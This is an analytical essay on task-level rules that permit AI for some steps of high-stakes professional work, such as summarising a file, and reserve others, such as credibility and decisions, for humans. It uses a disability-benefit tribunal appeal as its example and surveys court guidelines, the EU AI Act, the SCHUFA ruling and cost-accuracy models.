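# Task-level boundaries on AI assistance in high-stakes professional judgement

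## What a task-level boundary is

A task-level boundary is a rule that permits artificial intelligence (AI) for some steps of a piece of work and prohibits it for others. The steps where AI is allowed are called permitted tasks, and those kept for the human professional are called reserved tasks. Courts, hospitals, academic conferences and regulators have begun to write such rules now that chatbots can summarise a long file or draft a decision. The *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales in October 2026, sets the aim that AI should "support but not replace judicial decision-making". To turn that aim into a boundary, someone has to specify which parts of a judge's work count as support.

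### A disability-benefit appeal in seven steps

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit for people whose long-term illness or disability makes everyday life harder. It has two parts, daily living and mobility, and claimants score points in each for difficulty with listed activities such as cooking, washing or following a route. Eight points in either part earn its standard rate, and twelve earn a higher rate. If the Department for Work and Pensions turns down a claim, the claimant can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge sits with a medical member and a member who has experience of disability. The three decide together, but for simplicity this example follows the judge.

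She begins by reading the file: the claim form, the department's assessment, the family doctor's records, perhaps a letter from a relative. She summarises it, if only in her own notes, to see what is in dispute. She then finds the legal wording that assigns points to each activity and the earlier decisions that interpret it.

The judge then hears the claimant and assesses credibility. A tribunal may disbelieve a claimant, but it must explain why. CPAG (2025), a charity that advises on benefits, cites as a good example a tribunal that pointed to inconsistencies and implausibilities in the claimant's account. Next the judge finds the facts, such as how far the claimant can walk and whether they can cook safely alone. In *MAH v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the Upper Tribunal required tribunals to base their findings on evidence, avoid speculation and make a clear finding on every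 matter that the decision needs. The judge then decides the appeal.

Last, she writes her reasons. CPAG explains that the parties first receive a short decision notice and can then ask for a full statement of reasons, so the judge may well write it some time after the decision is sent.

### High-stakes professional judgement

The appeal is an example of a wider class of work that includes a doctor's diagnosis and a referee's verdict on a scientific paper. Work belongs to this class if its consequences are serious, competent people can disagree about the answer, and a named person is accountable for the result.

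Claimants may depend on the money at stake in a PIP appeal. Social security appeals that ended between April and June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Of the PIP appeals that reached a hearing, 67% were decided in the claimant's favour. That figure covers only people who appealed and persisted, but for them the judge's work very often changed the outcome.

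*Tribunal Decision-Making*, by Genn and Thomas, provides unusually direct evidence of disagreement between panels. They gave one real appeal to 66 different panels during their normal working day. It concerned a ten-year-old boy with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, under the benefit that PIP later replaced for adults. 48% of the panels allowed the appeal and 52% rejected it. The researchers chose a finely balanced case to divide people, so the split doesn't measure how often panels disagree in general, but it does show that trained people can read the same law and reach opposite results. The form of the evidence also mattered. Only 24% of panels allowed the appeal on the original papers alone, compared with 50% of those who also received the extra information from the hearing in writing and 60% of those who also watched a film of the hearing. Nothing can settle whether the boy should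 have had the benefit in the way that a biopsy can often settle whether a radiologist read a scan correctly, so it is hard to say how accurate an AI system would be at the same job.

Under the guidance to judges, the named person is personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name, according to *Judicial AI guidance updated*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Converting miles into metres falls outside the class because it has one right answer. Recommending a film also falls outside it because, although people disagree, the stakes are low.

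### The boundary and its three rivals

A simple task-level boundary for the appeal would let the judge use AI to index the file, summarise it and search for case law. She would then assess credibility, find the facts, decide and write without it.

One judge has set and published a narrower limit on his own use of AI. In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a tax case, Judge Christopher McNall had to decide which documents the tax authority must disclose in eleven appeals, with about £15 million at stake. He used AI mainly to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft, and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research, and he described the work of weighing the arguments and framing the order as "entirely mine".

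Three other kinds of rule could be used instead of a task-level boundary. The first is a total ban, which keeps AI out of every step. A ban is easy to state, and any trace of AI in the judge's work is a breach, so nobody has to argue about where summarising stops and evaluating starts. But the judge also loses harmless help, such as having four hundred pages put into date order.

A signature rule goes to the other extreme and allows AI everywhere, provided that a person signs. Under it, a program could assess the claimant's credibility and draft the whole decision, and the judge would comply by reading the draft and signing it. We would know who was accountable for the decision, but not whether she had done the reasoning behind it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, a theoretical paper about company executives, argues that authorising a decision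 takes more than a signature, because the person who signs must have access to the relevant uncertainty and a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the decision. McNall wrote in his ruling that he was the decision-maker and was responsible for the material, which would satisfy a signature rule. He also wrote that he had done the evaluating himself, which matters only if some steps are reserved for the judge.

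A case-sorting rule divides whole cases instead of steps. For example, AI might handle appeals about missed deadlines from beginning to end, but have no part in any appeal where the claimant's honesty is in dispute. The judge then doesn't have to work out which step of a case she has reached. But someone must sort each case before anyone knows it well, and an appeal about a deadline can turn out to depend on whether the claimant is telling the truth about when a letter arrived.

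Practitioners can mix these. McNall thought his application was well suited to AI because it was a discrete matter, decided on paper, in which he heard no evidence and did not have to judge anyone's honesty. He first decided that the case was suitable, then set a limit on AI's use within it. Most PIP appeals with an oral hearing would fail his test at the fourth step.

### Four functions that a machine can take over

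Unlike a total ban or a signature rule, a task-level boundary assumes that the work can be divided into steps. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. A designer can automate each to a different degree. When the function is choosing, a computer at the low end only lists the options. Further up it recommends one, further still it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time, and at the top it acts without consulting anyone.

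An advisory tool, which gives a score, recommendation or draft that a person is free to reject, belongs in the lower part of that range. The override rate is the share of cases in which the person departs from the tool's recommendation. If a tool recommended an outcome in 100 PIP appeals and the judge decided differently in four, the rate would be 4%. That figure alone doesn't show whether the tool was right in the other 96 appeals or the judge had stopped checking.

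The seven steps of the appeal map onto the four functions roughly as follows.

| Step | Function | Under the simple boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Acquiring information | Permitted |
| Summarise it | Acquiring and analysing | Permitted |
| Find the law | Acquiring, then analysing | Permitted |
| Assess credibility | Analysing | Reserved |
| Find the facts | Analysing, with some choosing | Reserved |
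| Decide the appeal | Choosing | Reserved |
| Write the reasons | Acting | Reserved |

The four functions fit a judge's work imperfectly. If a rule let AI acquire and analyse information and left only the choosing to people, AI would assess credibility, because working out whether a story is coherent is analysis. That is probably not what most people mean by supporting a judge. Writing the reasons is also hard to classify. It looks like execution when the decision has already been issued, but a judge who finds that she cannot write convincing reasons has learned something about her decision. The four functions therefore give us a vocabulary for describing a boundary, but they don't determine where it should go.

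A deeper difficulty is that the steps affect one another. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An appeal that involved no AI shows how this can happen. In the Upper Tribunal's *YC v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026), a PIP claimant had said that her local shop was five doors from her house. During a break, the First-tier panel looked on Google Maps, found the shop to be 0.3 miles away, and later gave this as its first example of why it did not believe her. The panel had looked up the wrong shop, and the right one was 130 metres away. The Upper Tribunal found that the panel had given her no opportunity to address the map evidence. The mistake "coloured all further findings", including those on cooking, washing and dressing, and the Upper Tribunal sent the whole case to a fresh panel.

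Looking up a distance is about as pure a piece of information-gathering as the workflow contains, and almost any boundary would permit a machine to do it. The harm came later, in steps that human beings carried out themselves. (Even the correction has a slip in it. The Upper Tribunal judge converted 0.3 miles into metres with an online tool, and neither party objected. The judgment gives 536.4 metres, which is a third of a mile; 0.3 miles is about 483. Nothing turned on it.)

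Hill proposes a mechanism for this kind of failure called qualification attrition, in which caveats drop out as an analysis passes from person to person. "Option A is best if demand holds up and the supplier stays" becomes "Option A is best". Each summary may be reasonable, but the last person still commits to a decision on weaker grounds than anyone intended. Hill has no data on how often this happens, but *YC* appears to contain an example. The family doctor had noted that the claimant "lives with partner although he works a lot. Little support around". The panel's reasons described her as often alone, and the panel used this against her claim that her partner had to prompt her through the day.

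### What can go wrong on the human side

Suppose a program had written that paraphrase. A judge who adopts it without opening the doctor's note shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine does not flag. An example of the latter is a judge who never learns of a psychiatrist's letter because the program left it out of the summary.

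Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgement, even when the person tries to judge independently. The judge might see a draft awarding four points, put it aside, work conscientiously through the evidence and arrive at six. Without the draft she would have arrived at nine, and the claimant would have been awarded the benefit. More checking is the natural remedy for automation bias, but it may do little against anchoring, since this judge did check. A commit-first rule is meant to counter anchoring by requiring the professional to record her own judgement before seeing the AI's output. The judge would write down whether she believed the claimant and only then open the program's assessment. Genn and Thomas used much the same method for research. Each panel member recorded a view at every stage, and 22% changed their minds between the first reading and the final decision.

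Other harms take years to appear. Deskilling is the loss of an ability a professional once had, through lack of practice. A judge who has worked from AI summaries for five years may no longer notice when two medical reports contradict each other, which becomes a problem when the system is down. Her newly appointed colleague may never have learned to notice. This is failure to acquire skill, in which a trainee never gains an ability because a tool did the work that would have taught it. The remedies differ because the first judge needs to refresh a skill, while her colleague needs to learn it for the first time.

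Boundary erosion happens when AI use gradually spreads from permitted to reserved tasks, or when a human step formally remains but comes to involve little judgement. Hill describes the spread as permission for one limited use silently becoming authority for a wider one, as when people start to treat a summarising program as an independent check. In the tribunal, the judge might first ask the program for a summary and, some months later, ask it to list the inconsistencies in the claimant's evidence, which is most of a credibility assessment. The second form is harder to see from outside. The judge might still make every credibility finding herself, as the rule demands, but spend only half a minute on each and base it on the tone of the summary.

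According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, the tribunal received 46,000 social security appeals between April and June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. It closed 31,000 in the same period and had 129,000 open at the end of June. Anyone who proposes a task-level boundary for work like this has to say where the line should go, and whether people will keep to it when they have a backlog, a target and a tool that is nearly always right.

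## What current rules permit and prohibit

Nearly all courts that have written AI rules for their judges reserve the decision itself for the judge. They agree much less about the steps leading up to it, and some use verbs so vague that it is hard to tell what would break the rule. Legislators in Illinois, California and the European Union have tried to draw similar lines for therapists, insurers and suppliers of AI systems.

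### England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to the judge in the PIP appeal, as well as to clerks and other staff. It lists a few useful tasks: summarising large bodies of text, suggesting topics for a presentation, and administrative work such as sorting emails or transcribing meetings. It lists legal research and legal analysis as tasks "not recommended".

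The objection to using chatbots for research is that the judge may be unable to check the result, though they can usefully remind her of a case she would recognise. The objection to using them for analysis is that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That describes the chatbots of October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

"Not recommended" is weaker than a prohibition. The firmer rules concern the judge's own conduct. She must check the accuracy of AI output before relying on it, keep private information out of public chatbots, and always read the underlying documents. Because she has to read the documents anyway, a summary saves her little time and can only help her find her way around them or notice something she missed.

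It is also hard for anyone else to know whether she has read them. Judges have no general duty to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so Judge McNall, in the tax case, disclosed more about his use of AI than the guidance required.

The position statement of October 2026 has a different audience: the senior judges and officials who choose and test AI tools. It prohibits AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion (Scottish Legal News, *England*, 2026). A steering group under the lead judge for AI must assess each new product or use before it goes ahead. The responsible judge must also have "reviewed, verified and approved" every output used in judicial work (Rose, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, 2026). The judiciary has piloted AI for tasks including summarising,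 transcribing, redacting, building chronologies and analysing documents (Rose, 2026).

Much depends on how "displacing" is interpreted. If a program lists the inconsistencies in a claimant's evidence, one could argue that it has supported the judge's assessment of credibility, because she can still weigh each item, or that it has displaced most of that assessment. The statement's wording fits both readings, and "document analysis" might well include such a list.

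### Rules that reserve little more than the decision

The US federal courts' interim guidance sets a still vaguer boundary. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A task force wrote the guidance, which judges and staff throughout the federal courts received on 31 July 2025. It cautions against delegating "core judicial functions", including deciding cases, to AI and recommends extreme caution when using AI for novel legal questions. Users should verify everything an AI tool produces and remain accountable for it. The guidance leaves task-level boundaries to individual courts, encouraging each to consider defining the tasks for which its staff may use approved tools.

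"Delegating" raises the same difficulty as "displacing". A judge who asks for a draft ruling, reads it and changes two paragraphs could sincerely deny that she delegated anything. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, a survey of such rules, includes some with even weaker wording. South Korean guidelines tell judges not to rely "exclusively" on AI to find facts and apply the law, which leaves room for heavy reliance. South Carolina's Supreme Court forbids judges and staff to draft orders with generative AI "without direct human oversight and approval", so AI may draft an order if a person oversees and approves it. The High Court of Kerala in India is much stricter. It prohibits the use of AI for decisions or legal reasoning, and it requires courts to record every use of an AI tool and how a person verified the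 result.

### Quebec's distinction between describing and selecting

Quebec's courts have come closest to a full task-level boundary. The chief judges of the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Quebec and the municipal courts signed common guidelines on 31 August 2026, some months after the press found non-existent case law in a judge's decision. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the episode added to the sense of urgency.

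The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* reserves for judges legal reasoning, the analysis of facts, the assessment of evidence and credibility, the outcome, and the writing of analytical reasons. It also advises judges not to use AI to look for outside information that might affect the decision unless the parties have had a chance to argue about it. The panel in *YC* broke much the same principle by using Google Maps.

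Judges may consider AI for a few accessory tasks. They may use it to correct or translate text they have already written, except a draft judgment. They may also use it to arrange events they have already identified into a chronology, find information within a particular document, or produce a "strictly descriptive" summary. The guidelines explain that phrase by distinguishing descriptive selection, which reports what someone said or wrote, and in what order, in a way the judge can check against the source, from normative selection, which determines what is relevant, decisive or credible. Only the judge may carry out normative selection.

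This is a more careful distinction than most courts have attempted, but I doubt that an ordinary summary can satisfy it.

A program that reduces four hundred pages to three must leave out almost everything, and it in effect treats what it omits as irrelevant. The family doctor's note in *YC* recorded that the claimant lived with her partner and that he worked a lot. A summary that kept only one of those facts could be accurate and checkable against the source but still favour one side. The rule for chronologies avoids this problem because the machine only arranges material the judge has already selected. A judge could treat summaries the same way by asking for, say, every passage that mentions cooking instead of the main points.

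The conditions on data narrow the permission further. A judge may not give an AI tool draft judgments, notes on a pending case or legally protected information, and anything she submits must contain nothing confidential or identifying. According to the guidelines, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories, and Quebec's judges have no approved, secure tool. A judge there may therefore, in principle, have AI summarise a file of medical records, but she would first have to remove everything that identified the patient.

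An annex offers judges an optional checklist of eight steps. Under the seventh, a judge should abstain unless she formulated her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of having done so. The checklist is not binding.

### New South Wales: a rule by type of document

The Supreme Court of New South Wales regulates how lawyers and litigants use generative AI according to the document they are producing. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts and reproduces the same rule. Lawyers and litigants may use generative AI to produce chronologies, indexes, witness lists and summaries of documents. They may also use it to help with written submissions if the author verifies that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. The author may not leave this verification to another AI tool.

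The court prohibits AI-generated content in affidavits, witness statements and character references because these documents should reflect "a person's own knowledge". Nobody may use AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence, and the document must state that nobody did. Experts may use AI to help draft their reports only with the court's permission. They must then disclose which parts it helped to prepare and must normally keep a record of the prompts.

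Such a rule is easier to apply than one that refers to analysis or reasoning, because anyone can see whether a document is an affidavit. The required statement also means that a person who uses AI must lie in writing to conceal it. However, the practice note permits AI for work "merely preparatory" to drafting an affidavit. If a lawyer has a program draft questions for a witness, and perhaps list points that would help the case, the witness may answer entirely in her own words and still give evidence that the program shaped. The rule therefore still depends on distinguishing between tasks as well as between documents.

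The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges* (November 2024) says that judges should not use generative AI to formulate reasons, to assess or analyse evidence in preparation for giving reasons, or to proofread draft judgments. They may use it for secondary legal research if they verify the results and also do research by traditional methods.

### Therapists in Illinois and insurers in California

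Unlike most court guidance, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, specifies a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative support, which includes scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. They may also use it for supplementary support, which includes preparing client records and therapy notes, tracking progress in anonymised data, and finding outside services for a client. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and obtain the client's consent.

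The Act then prohibits therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or mental states, or generate treatment plans "without review and approval" by the professional. The last prohibition is softer than the others because it implies that AI may write a treatment plan if a therapist reviews and approves it, although a treatment plan looks very much like a therapeutic decision. Elsewhere the Act confines AI to administrative and supplementary support, and neither definition mentions treatment plans. A cautious therapist would therefore not rely on the exception. AI-written therapy notes raise the same problem as Quebec's summaries, because the program determines which of the client's remarks the therapist will later find in them.

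California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, restricts how health insurers use AI to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. An AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that determination, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A tool that assists with the decision must use the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on group data.

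This law differs from most of the court rules in two ways. It prescribes what the human decision-maker has to look at, so a physician who only glanced at the tool's output would breach it even if she signed every refusal herself. It also omits approving a request from the list of things the tool may not do, which suggests that an insurer may automate approvals and must involve a physician only when the patient stands to lose something. However, the law's next sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for a professional, which, read literally, would include approvals. The field records are the place to check whether insurers' physicians actually consider what such laws require them to.

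### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't prohibit AI from helping judges, but it classes certain uses as high-risk, which gives suppliers and users extra duties such as keeping logs and arranging human oversight. These uses include helping a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to specific facts, which would cover most of the work in a benefit appeal.

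Article 6(3) then takes some systems out again if they pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if its supplier intends it for any of the following:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the language of a finished document
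- detecting departures from a person's earlier pattern of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a task preparatory to an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating a file

The supplier makes this classification itself and must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market. A judge may therefore find that a software company has already decided whether her tool does only preparatory work. However, a system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate something about them, always counts as high-risk, so a program that scored a claimant's likely reliability could never qualify as preparatory.

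The list of exemptions is based on the assumption that a tool intended only for preparation won't materially influence the result. That may be true of an index, but it is much less obvious for a summary. Experiments can test this assumption about human behaviour.

Courts and their suppliers do not yet have to meet these duties. The Act as passed applied them to high-risk uses of this kind from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 December 2027.

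### SCHUFA: when a score becomes the decision

The EU's Court of Justice had already considered whether a preparatory step can amount to a decision. SCHUFA, a private German company, uses personal data to calculate how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

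The answer depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For Article 22 to apply, the score itself had to be a decision, come from automated processing alone, and affect OQ significantly.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about a person. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. On the score's effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score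 was low.

It also explained that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the scoring to OQ, and the bank could not do so because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Two organisations could then avoid accounting for a decision by dividing it between them.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, any legal line between preparing a decision and making it depends on what happens after the preparation. The same score might be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. The supplier cannot settle which it is by calling its product advisory, nor can the bank by keeping a person in the loan office. The Council of Europe's draft guidelines on generative AI in courts provide that its outputs are never binding, but that is a weak safeguard, since SCHUFA's score was not formally binding either.

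The Court did not, however, explain how to measure "strongly". A low override rate could not settle the matter, since careful agreement produces one too, and the judgment offers no other test. It also concerns a score about a person. A summary that quietly omits a psychiatrist's letter might influence the outcome just as much, but it would be far harder to describe as an automated decision about the claimant. (British courts are not bound by the ruling, which came after the United Kingdom had left the EU.)

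### The same step under different rules

Judges of the Supreme Court of Victoria "must not use GenAI for judicial decision-making", but may use AI to organise and summarise case materials, help with legal research and proofread (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2026). The table shows how these rules, the New South Wales rules for judges and three other sets of rules apply to each step of the benefit appeal. "High-risk" in the last column means permitted with extra duties.

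| Step | England and Wales | Quebec | New South Wales | Victoria | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Judge must read the documents; AI may assist | AI may locate passages in a given document | No specific rule | AI may organise and locate material, but does not replace reading | Indexing and search probably exempt |
| Summarise it | Useful, if checked | Strictly descriptive summaries only | Unclear; prohibited if it amounts to analysing evidence | Permitted | Unclear; exempt if only preparatory |
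| Find the law | Not recommended, except as a reminder | Only within a given source | Secondary research, if verified | Permitted as an aid | High-risk |
| Assess credibility and find the facts | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | High-risk |
| Decide the appeal | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | High-risk; final decision should stay human |
| Write the reasons | AI may not displace judicial reasoning | Analysis reserved; AI may supply descriptive passages | Reserved, including proofreading | AI may proofread | Polishing a finished text probably exempt |

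The US interim guidance restricts little besides the use of AI to decide cases. At the other extreme, some courts permit no AI use. The Court of Appeal of Newfoundland and Labrador said in a survey for Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* that it does not sanction generative AI for judges or law clerks, although it has no written rules on it.

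Rules differ most sharply on ordinary tasks. A judge in Victoria may have AI proofread a judgment, but a judge in New South Wales may not give it any part of one. Victoria also permits AI as an aid to legal research. England and Wales advise against this, as does Ireland, whose guidelines closely follow the English ones, according to Irish Legal News' *Irish judges told they can use AI for some tasks*. Rules on summarising differ between professions as well as between courts. English judges may have AI summarise a file, but reviewers for ICML, a large machine-learning conference, may not have it summarise a paper under the stricter of the conference's two policies.

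This is partly because the same prohibition can have quite different reasons behind it. Judges in Sydney must keep draft judgments away from AI, and one risk listed in their guidelines is that a chatbot may store and reuse what a user types. A secure system would remove that risk. England's approved tools must already keep data in the United Kingdom and have no web access. Unreliable citations are another common reason, which better tools or easier checking would weaken.

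Other reasons do not depend on the state of the technology. Quebec's chief judges call judging an exclusively human act that requires moral responsibility, and they would presumably say the same of a program that never made a mistake. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes an older statement by Victoria's Supreme Court, which did not use AI for decisions because AI "does not engage in a reasoning process". This reason is harder to classify because it might be about what AI could do at the time or about its nature.

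The distinction matters because courts intend to keep revising these rules. New South Wales replaced its practice note for lawyers before the first version took effect, and the note was under review again in 2026, according to the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Better tools are a reason to permit AI for a task that a court reserved because the tools were poor, but not for one it reserved because a person ought to do it. Many of the current texts include both kinds of reason, so readers cannot tell which prohibitions the drafters would be willing to lift.

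## Principles for deciding where the line goes

A line drawn because AI makes errors can fall in a quite different place from one drawn for reasons that would apply even to a flawless AI.

### When checking costs less than doing

Suppose a judge could either go through a claimant's medical records herself or have a program extract the relevant entries and then check its list. The program saves her time, but some of its mistakes will get past her. If only cost and accuracy matter, a rule should permit the program when

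cost of checking + e(1 − d)L < cost of doing + hL

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the checker catches, h is the error rate of a person working unaided, and L is the loss from each uncaught error. The term e(1 − d)L is therefore the average loss from AI errors that the checker misses.

Suppose that checking costs £30, doing the work costs £120, an uncaught error costs £10,000, and the judge errs in 2% of cases when she works alone.

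| AI's error rate (e) | Share of errors caught (d) | AI plus checking | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | £130 | £320 |
| 10% | 0.71 | £320 | £320 |
| 10% | 0.5 | £530 | £320 |
| 1% | 0.5 | £80 | £320 |
| 1% | 0 | £130 | £320 |

When an AI errs in 10% of cases, the case for using it depends on how many of its errors the checker catches. Using the AI is much better than having the judge work alone if the checker catches nine errors in ten, and much worse if she catches half. The break-even point is 71%. If an error costs £100,000 instead of £10,000, that point rises only to 79%. It can never exceed 1 − h/e, or 80%, where h is the judge's error rate alone and e is the AI's, because at that point exactly as many errors get past the checker as the judge would make alone.

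In this example, if the AI's error rate is below 2.9% (say, 1%), using it results in fewer errors even if the checker catches none of its mistakes. A line based on the AI's error rate therefore moves as models improve.

By the same arithmetic, the checker also stops being worth paying for once the AI makes few enough errors. A £30 check is worthwhile only if it prevents more than £30 of loss. At a 1% error rate, the judge has to catch at least three errors in ten to justify the time, and at 0.2% even a judge who caught every error would cost more than she saved. In *HAIF*, a proposed framework for managing teams that include AI, Bara (2026) calls this the adoption paradox, meaning that the better AI becomes, the harder it is to justify overseeing it.

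In practice, d and the cost of checking are the difficult quantities. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a workshop of academics, companies and regulators, favours delegating more when a qualified person can inspect the output and spot a failure, when someone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and when a wrong decision has minor consequences. In the formula, easy inspection raises d and lowers the cost of checking, while recoverable errors and low stakes reduce L.

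A summary is hard to check. To find out what the AI left out of a four-hundred-page file, the judge has to read the file, so checking the summary costs about as much as writing it. If both cost £120, the AI with the 10% error rate is the better choice only when she catches more than 80% of its errors. Bara adds that organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, yet need those same people to check its work, and that polished output tends to receive less scrutiny than it needs. He offers no measurements, but where errors are subtle, it is hard to avoid needing skilled checkers.

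The formula also requires an agreed correct answer. The appeal that divided Genn and Thomas's panels has none, so neither e nor h has a value that everyone would accept for that decision. Accuracy can settle who should extract dates from a file, but it is much less help in settling who should decide whether to believe the claimant.

### Tan's five arrangements for engineering

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a way of sorting the steps of safety-critical engineering that depends less on a person's vigilance. Engineers divide the work into units small enough for a single rule to suit each one, then assign every unit to one of five types:

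- Type A, deterministic checks: AI produces the item, and conventional software admits it only if it meets a written specification.
- Type B, statistical admission: software cannot check each item fully, so experts grade a sample, and a gate calibrated on that sample decides which later items to admit.
- Type C, human judgement: an authorised person either produces the item with AI's advice or decides whether to accept AI's draft.
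- Type D, retained tools: an established conventional program already does the job, and AI would add nothing worth having.
- Type E, no AI.

The engineer sorts each unit in a fixed order. If a proven tool already does the job well enough, the engineer keeps it. Otherwise, if AI has nothing useful to contribute or the organisation forbids it to contribute, the unit goes to Type E. If AI may contribute but its output may not become the finished item, a person produces the item with AI as adviser. For the remaining units, the engineer checks AI's output with a deterministic check if one has already been built, or a statistical one if not. If neither has been built, a person decides whether to accept or reject the draft.

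Tan does not rank the types, because they guarantee different things. A sound deterministic check ensures that every admitted item meets the specification. Human acceptance ensures only that an authorised person accepted the item, not that the item is correct.

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the beam that runs along an aircraft's wing. Of the 17 units, one was Type A, ten were Type C and six were Type D. None were Type B or E. The Type A unit was a program, written by Claude Opus 5.5, that generates the shape of the spar. The program passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. Tan had already tested the checking software on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs that it had to reject.

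In the stress analysis, the highest relevant stress in one part of the spar was 246.5 megapascals, about half of the 469 allowed. But Tan's rule also required that figure to change by no more than 5% when the software divided the spar into smaller pieces, and it changed by 25.9%. The result therefore did not count as a pass, and the question went to a human. Tan had written the rule to allow for unstable results at the root, where the spar is clamped, but the instability appeared at the tip. The software had applied the rule correctly, but the rule did not cover everything it should have.

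Tan carried out the reviews personally, ran the workflow once and had no manual version to compare it with. The case shows that an engineer can follow the framework, but not that the framework makes designs safer or cheaper.

Statistical admission did not feature in the case because it needs a recurring type of work. It also needs more evidence than one might expect. If an AI's true error rate is p, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p shows that, after n independent trials without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 30 flawless summaries, we can conclude only that the rate is below about 10%. Establishing a rate below 1% takes 299, and a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. Someone must know the right answer in every trial, the trials must resemble the work to come, and the count must restart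 with each new version of the model.

Tan also derives a comparison with the existing process that exposes an easy mistake in choosing h. Assume that people handle the cases the gate rejects as well as they would have without AI. The change in the share of correct results is then at least

share of cases admitted × (human error rate on those cases − AI's error rate on them − specification gap)

where the specification gap is the share of admitted items that meet the written specification but not the real need. Suppose the gate admits 80% of cases, and the last two terms are 1% each. Against a human error rate of 2%, the AI process is at least as good. But a gate tends to admit the easy cases, and if people err on only 0.5% of those, the formula gives 0.8 × (0.5 − 1 − 1), or −1.2 percentage points, so the AI process could be worse. An expert's overall error rate is the wrong comparison when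 the machine takes only the simple work.

Little of a judge's work would qualify for Type A. Software can confirm that a cited case exists, but nobody has written a specification for checking whether the case supports the argument. Assessing credibility would be Type C or Type E, depending on whether the court permits AI to contribute. Tan treats that permission as an input to the framework, so the court has to look elsewhere for reasons to grant or refuse it.

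### A right to a human decision

One candidate principle is legitimacy, the idea that people are entitled to have a human decide matters that seriously affect them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the provision at issue in SCHUFA, comes close to creating such a right. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines the possible justifications for this right and accepts none of them as a general basis for it. His argument concerns decisions that governments make in large numbers and for which they have plenty of past data, including welfare decisions.

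He begins with a case that seems to favour the right. An automated background check flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused federal housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into the result and found that it was wrong. Huq replies that we should count all the errors a system makes, including those that human review adds. People who appeal are not always those with the best cases, and a reviewer will sometimes reverse a correct refusal. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. He also points out that after the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply. (Different sentences are not necessarily wrong sentences, as he acknowledges.)

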